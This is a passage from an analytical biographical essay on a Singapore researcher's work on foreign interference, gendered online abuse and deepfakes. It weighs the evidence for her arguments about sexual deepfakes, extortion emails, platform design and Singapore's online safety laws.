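In March 2019 she and Wu Shang-Su published a short article on China's social credit system in The Interpreter, the Lowy Institute's magazine. The system is a collection of schemes that reward or penalise people and companies for their recorded conduct. The article's subtitle, "the black market and inequalities", suggests a focus on effects inside China, so it differs somewhat from her work on foreign interference.

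RSIS published *A Landscape Survey of Foreign Investment Screening Measures and Relevance for Singapore* in August 2023. In investment screening, governments review foreign purchases of companies or other assets for national security risks. The subject follows from the 2020 reports. In those reports, trade and business ties count as ordinary influence, but dependence on a foreign supplier of critical technology, such as 5G networks, can give another state power over a country.

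### Attribution and effects

Public sources can show which tactics people have used and how governments responded. The footnotes in *Cases* show, for example, that the account of Huang Jing depends on a statement by the ministry that acted against him. By comparing cases, officials can also learn to look beyond false news, since a secret loan or a front organisation may matter more. But the collection cannot show how common each tactic is, because it covers only operations that failed or that a government or journalist chose to expose, and probably omits successful secret ones.

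Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an operation. Haciyakupoglu describes a study of Twitter bots that attacked PH before Malaysia's election. The bots' names were in Cyrillic script, which suggested that Russian speakers had created them, but their pictures matched BN's campaign material. The operator could have been a foreign contractor working for BN, a supporter acting alone or someone else who had bought ready-made accounts. DFRLab's *Information defense* (2021) makes the general point that domestic and foreign manipulation are often hard to separate in practice.

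Governments may have intelligence that settles such questions, but outside researchers usually cannot check it. Shashi Jayakumar, then the head of CENS, said in the first part of the ministry's interview, *Foreign Interference*, that Singapore was extremely careful about attribution and that people should assume hostile information campaigns happen regularly. That assumption is reasonable for planning defences, but it is not evidence that foreigners were behind any particular set of posts.

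Effects are even harder to establish. *Cases* includes the 2017 leak of hacked data from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, which reached 47,000 tweets in three hours with the help of automated accounts. The tweet count does not show how many French voters saw the material or changed their minds, and Macron won the election.

The same gap affects countermeasures. *Counter-FIMI*, a NATO StratCom COE report on efforts to disrupt foreign information manipulation, acknowledges that "remarkably little" is known about which interventions work. A government could learn more by recording how far a campaign had spread before intervening, then comparing the outcome with that of similar campaigns it left alone. It would still need surveys or experiments to find out whether people's beliefs had changed.

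## Commentary and edited work on gendered online harm and deepfakes

From 2021, Haciyakupoglu also published on online abuse and its effects on women. Her usual co-author was Yasmine Wong, a Senior Analyst at CENS who works on social cohesion and relations between groups. Together they produced a policy report, an edited book and a magazine article. Haciyakupoglu returned to the subject in a 2024 article on deepfakes, written with Anuradha Rao.

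### The webinars, the policy report and the book

In May 2021, CENS and the High Commission of Canada in Singapore held three webinars on the risks and opportunities of digital space for women and men. Haciyakupoglu and Wong edited the event report, *Gender, Security and Digital Space* (RSIS, 2021). They then built on the webinars in a policy report with the same main title, which RSIS published on 13 December 2021.

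Haciyakupoglu and Wong's book, *Gender and Security in Digital Space*, followed a year later. It has ten chapters by scholars and practitioners on access to the internet, harassment and disinformation. The two editors wrote the introduction, and Haciyakupoglu also wrote the fifth chapter, "Online Harassment and the Space for Political Speech", about people who campaign for gender equality in Malaysia. In it she returns to activism, an interest that goes back to Gezi, and to Malaysia, whose "fake news" law she had studied in 2018. Other contributors cover internet shutdowns, the response of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to gendered violence online, and digital literacy for women. RSIS gives the publication date as 10 November 2022, but the imprint year is 2023, so libraries list the book as Haciyakupoglu and Wong (2023).

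In June 2022, the two wrote "Southeast Asia Must Be Wary of Gendered Cyber Abuse" for The Diplomat. According to the summary on the magazine's *Women's rights in Southeast Asia* page, they argued that digital abuse harms its victims in the real world, especially as new technologies blur the line between virtual spaces and reality.

Haciyakupoglu had a smaller part in UN Women's research brief *Women, Peace and Digital (In)Security in South-East Asia* (2024). UN Women based the brief on a study by Rebecca Emerson Keeler, a consultant. Haciyakupoglu and Fitriani Bintang Timur, who wrote the ASEAN chapter in the book, reviewed the study and made technical contributions to it.

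### Why harassment might be a security problem

In the policy report's summary, Haciyakupoglu and Wong give two reasons why insults and sexual threats on social media should concern people who work on security, not just the police and platform moderators.

One reason is that gendered abuse draws on stereotypes already present in a society and deepens the divisions around them. A foreign government that wants to weaken the society, or a domestic party that wants to discredit a rival, can then exploit those divisions. The other reason is that if women and members of marginalised groups expect abuse whenever they speak in public, some of them will stop speaking or never stand for office. The country then loses some democratic participation even if no hostile power is involved.

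Haciyakupoglu and Wong also write that women in many places have less access to the internet than men, and that an internet shutdown can cut them off from work, legal aid and information about how to help themselves. This harm does not require an abuser, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, treats it separately from online abuse in its analysis of gender and cybersecurity.

There is some evidence for the first reason. At the 2025 DRUMS conference, Surachanee Sriyai, a visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, described a deepfake from that year's Thai-Cambodian border dispute. It showed a Cambodian spokeswoman, Maly Socheata, being overtly friendly to Cambodia's senate president, Hun Sen. Sriyai attributed such material to non-state actors who wanted to discredit key figures. According to RSIS, Benjamin Loh of Monash University Malaysia told the same conference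 that anti-feminist and anti-LGBT rhetoric had increased in Malaysian influence efforts. Both examples show people using gender for political attack, one of them during an armed conflict, but neither shows how many people changed their minds.

The second reason is harder to test. Chatham House cites a British study in which Black and Asian women members of parliament were more likely to face online abuse. Such a study can show who receives abuse among people already in parliament, but the argument depends on people who decided not to stand, and the study leaves them out. To count them, a researcher would have to start following possible candidates before they decided whether to stand, and ask why some withdrew.

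The definitions also affect how much the argument covers. Haciyakupoglu and Wong define gendered disinformation as disinformation "with gender-specific undertones". Chatham House defines it as the deliberate spread of false information about gender issues. A made-up story that a woman minister owes her post to an affair clearly fits the first definition, but it fits the second less well because it is about one person and has little to do with any gender issue. The first, wider definition seems better for a study of harassment, since much of the abuse consists of false stories about individuals.

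Chatham House also cites Haciyakupoglu and Wong to explain why abuse spreads. Large social media platforms earn money from attention, and their algorithms favour posts that attract a lot of reactions. An offensive post about a woman politician draws both angry and approving replies, and the platform shows it to more people because both count as engagement. Moderation can counter this, but companies often spend too little on it, and it works better in some languages and regions than in others. On this account, the platform's design is partly responsible, and punishing individual abusers will not be enough.

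The most serious objection to treating harassment as a security issue is that governments may use the idea to justify overreach. Chatham House lists "state overreach" as a gendered cyber harm in its own right. Cybercrime laws may ban online content that offends public morals, for example, and the police may then enforce them against women or sexual minorities whose behaviour they disapprove of. Haciyakupoglu knew the general danger from Malaysia, where the government had presented its law as protection against falsehood. The objection is weaker if officials take "security" to mean the safety of the person under attack, which leaves less room for such laws, than if they take it to mean public order or national values. Haciyakupoglu and Wong's first reason, which concerns foreign powers and social divisions, is more open to the second meaning.

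### Deepfakes at a school and in ministers' inboxes

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to imitate a person's appearance or voice. Image-based sexual abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person, real or fabricated, without their consent, so making a deepfake nude can be abuse even if nobody shares it.

Haciyakupoglu and Rao's article on the subject, published on 16 December 2024, begins with two incidents from the previous month. Students at the Singapore Sports School had created and circulated nude deepfakes of female classmates. The school caned some of those responsible, suspended them from classes, training and boarding, and barred them from sports trips. Parents of the girls went to the police, and some asked for harsher punishment, such as expulsion. Shortly afterwards, news broke that more than 100 public servants,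 including five ministers, had received extortion emails with "compromising" deepfake images. Blackmail with sexual material is called "sextortion".

Haciyakupoglu and Rao conclude from the two cases that anyone can be a target, whether or not they are in public life. They focus mainly on the school, where they see problems of consent, sexuality, gender and poor awareness of online risks coming together. They treat deepfake nudes as a form of sharing intimate images without consent, which they class as image-based sexual abuse. Older forms of this abuse had already occurred in Singapore, including upskirt videos, hidden cameras and real faces pasted onto topless bodies. Haciyakupoglu and Rao mention a man who secretly filmed his wife's niece and edited her face into pornographic videos. In their account, generative AI reduces the skill and source material an abuser needs.

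The argument about consent applies to both incidents. Neither the girls nor the public servants had agreed to sexual images of themselves, and making such images without consent is wrong whoever the victim is. Only the school incident supports the argument about gender, because Haciyakupoglu and Rao do not give the sex of the public servants, and the blackmailers seem to have chosen them for their positions. The emails are good evidence that criminals now use sexual deepfakes, but they are not evidence that women are at greater risk.

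The two writers base that claim on other research, citing studies that suggest most survivors of image-based sexual abuse are women and that men are more likely to commit it. They limit the point to "some – if not all" forms of the abuse. They also cite a study by SG Her Empowerment (SHE), a Singapore non-profit, in which more than half of the young participants named the sexualisation or objectification of women as a negative effect of generative AI. That finding reflects what young people think and cannot show how often the abuse happens.

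Other Singapore surveys have similar findings and limits. Tech for Good Institute's *Criminalising emerging online harms, Gender Equality in the Digital Age* cites a poll in which 61% of women and 72% of men felt safe from online harms. It also reports that young women were twice as likely as young men to say they had experienced sexual harassment. These figures are useful background to the school case, but none counts deepfakes.

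Other parts of the article are less well supported. Haciyakupoglu and Rao discuss the "manosphere", a loose network of websites and influencers that promotes hostility to feminism, and want schools and parents to steer boys away from it. They offer no evidence that the boys at the Sports School had followed such material. The boys may have, or they may have found an easy tool and given little thought to the girls. The writers do say that one has to ask "uncomfortable questions" about intention when everyone involved is a minor and they know each other, but they don't answer them. They also mention a 240% rise in identity fraud in Singapore, but that figure covers all identity fraud, and deepfakes are only a part of it.

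### Remedies and Singapore's laws

Haciyakupoglu and Rao want several remedies at once, starting with the people who build the tools. Citing the researcher Maria Pawelec, they argue that open-source developers, specialised start-ups, makers of deepfake apps and staff at large technology companies should all help decide how to govern AI. They doubt that smaller firms will always have the means or motivation to build in safeguards, and think governments must step in where nobody can enforce good practice.

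Doowan Lee, of the company EdgeTheory, described a difficulty with this approach at the 2024 DRUMS conference. Lee said that some developers had adopted safeguards such as watermarks for AI-made content, while people traded unsanctioned language models on the dark web with little to stop them. Image generators raise the same problem. A duty on developers would still help in a case like the Sports School's if the students used an ordinary app, because teenagers are likely to use whatever is easiest to find, but it would do much less against professional blackmailers.

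The second remedy is detection tools. Forensic software looks for inconsistencies in an image or recording that are typical of deepfakes, and the two writers expect it to improve with time and wider use. They do not weigh this forecast against their own remark that deepfakes will also become more realistic. Detection also helps some victims more than others. If an official can show that a compromising picture is fake, the blackmailer loses most of his leverage. The same proof does much less for a girl whose classmates have passed round a nude deepfake of her, since many of them knew from the start that it was fake.

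Offences in Singapore's Penal Code already cover doctored photographs, so victims can turn to the criminal law. Haciyakupoglu and Rao point out that this may fail in practice because the victim may not know who made the image, a large online group may have shared it long before she hears of it, and the people responsible may live abroad. Reporting the crime is also distressing, so they ask for police officers trained to handle such cases sensitively.

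They discuss education at more length than any other remedy. They want young people to learn about consent, the law and decent behaviour online, and they would like the education ministry's work on sexuality and gender to reach beyond schools. The advice for officials is to report the email and not to contact or pay the sender. All of this is sensible, and teaching about consent at least fits the problem at the school. But the article includes no evaluation of any such programme, so a ministry cannot use it to estimate how many incidents a course would prevent.

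Oddly, these proposals leave out social media platforms. Haciyakupoglu and Wong asked in 2021 what such companies should do, but the deepfake article focuses mostly on AI developers. Yet a victim often most urgently needs the image taken down, and only the service that hosts it can do this quickly.

Singapore's laws have since moved in that direction. In October 2024, shortly before the school incident, Parliament had banned deepfakes of candidates during elections, but that law protects only candidates, for a few weeks at a time, and would not have helped the girls or, outside an election, the ministers. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, is much more relevant to the cases in the article. It provides for an Online Safety Commission, due to start work in June 2026, that can take reports from victims and order platforms to act on harmful content. Victims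 can therefore seek the removal of an image without first finding out who made it, which addresses one of the barriers Haciyakupoglu and Rao described.

Evidence on the election law is thin so far. At the 2025 DRUMS conference, Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore discussed a survey in which one in three respondents reported regularly coming across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to that year's general election. Soon suggested three possible reasons why the figure was not higher: campaigners may have held back, the law may have deterred them, or some content may have been too realistic for voters to recognise as manipulated. A survey cannot separate these explanations, because respondents can only report the fakes they noticed.

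### The DRUMS conference reports

Haciyakupoglu and Leong edited the reports on the 2024 and 2025 DRUMS conferences. CENS has held the conference every year since 2017. *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024* (Tan, Prada et al., 2025) summarises the talks of 19 and 20 November 2024, when 15 speakers addressed 180 participants. Haciyakupoglu was also one of the eleven rapporteurs for that report, which RSIS published in March 2025.

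Both reports briefly summarize each talk and the discussion after it, so the opinions in them belong to the speakers. This includes the opinions on AI, which came up in most sessions. Haciyakupoglu's own statements on AI in the 2024 article concern its misuse by people, including students, blackmailers, fraudsters and election propagandists. She does not discuss in that article whether AI systems might become dangerous in other ways.

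Several speakers doubted that deepfakes had much effect on elections. Graham Brookie, of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, said in 2024 that AI had been "pervasive, but not persuasive" in that year's elections, and that there was no known case of it definitely swinging a result. Lee was more worried. He described a deepfake, made to look like an international news report, that criticised Bangladesh's policy on Gaza and drew millions of views just before the country's January 2024 election. Both accounts can be true, since people can watch a video without changing their vote.

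In 2025, Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, gave a reason for the doubts, arguing that how a message travels matters more than how advanced the technology behind it is. Party workers join WhatsApp groups of relatives or neighbours and become trusted members. When one of them posts a false story, the others may feel obliged to agree or pass it on, especially if it comes from a senior family member. A crude fake can spread further in such a group than a polished one if it fits a story people already believe.

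If Udupa is right, detection software will do little against political deepfakes in private groups, because people there share things out of loyalty without checking them. Haciyakupoglu and Rao's call for more awareness comes closer to addressing the problem, but someone who has learned to spot a fake must still be willing to contradict a relative in front of the family.

These doubts do not apply to sexual deepfakes, which can do harm even when nobody believes them. A false video of a candidate, like the doctored crowd pictures at Gezi, works only if people believe it. Clint Watts of Microsoft told the 2025 conference that people tend not to fall for a deepfake of someone familiar to them. The girls at the Sports School were familiar to everyone who received the pictures, which made the humiliation worse.
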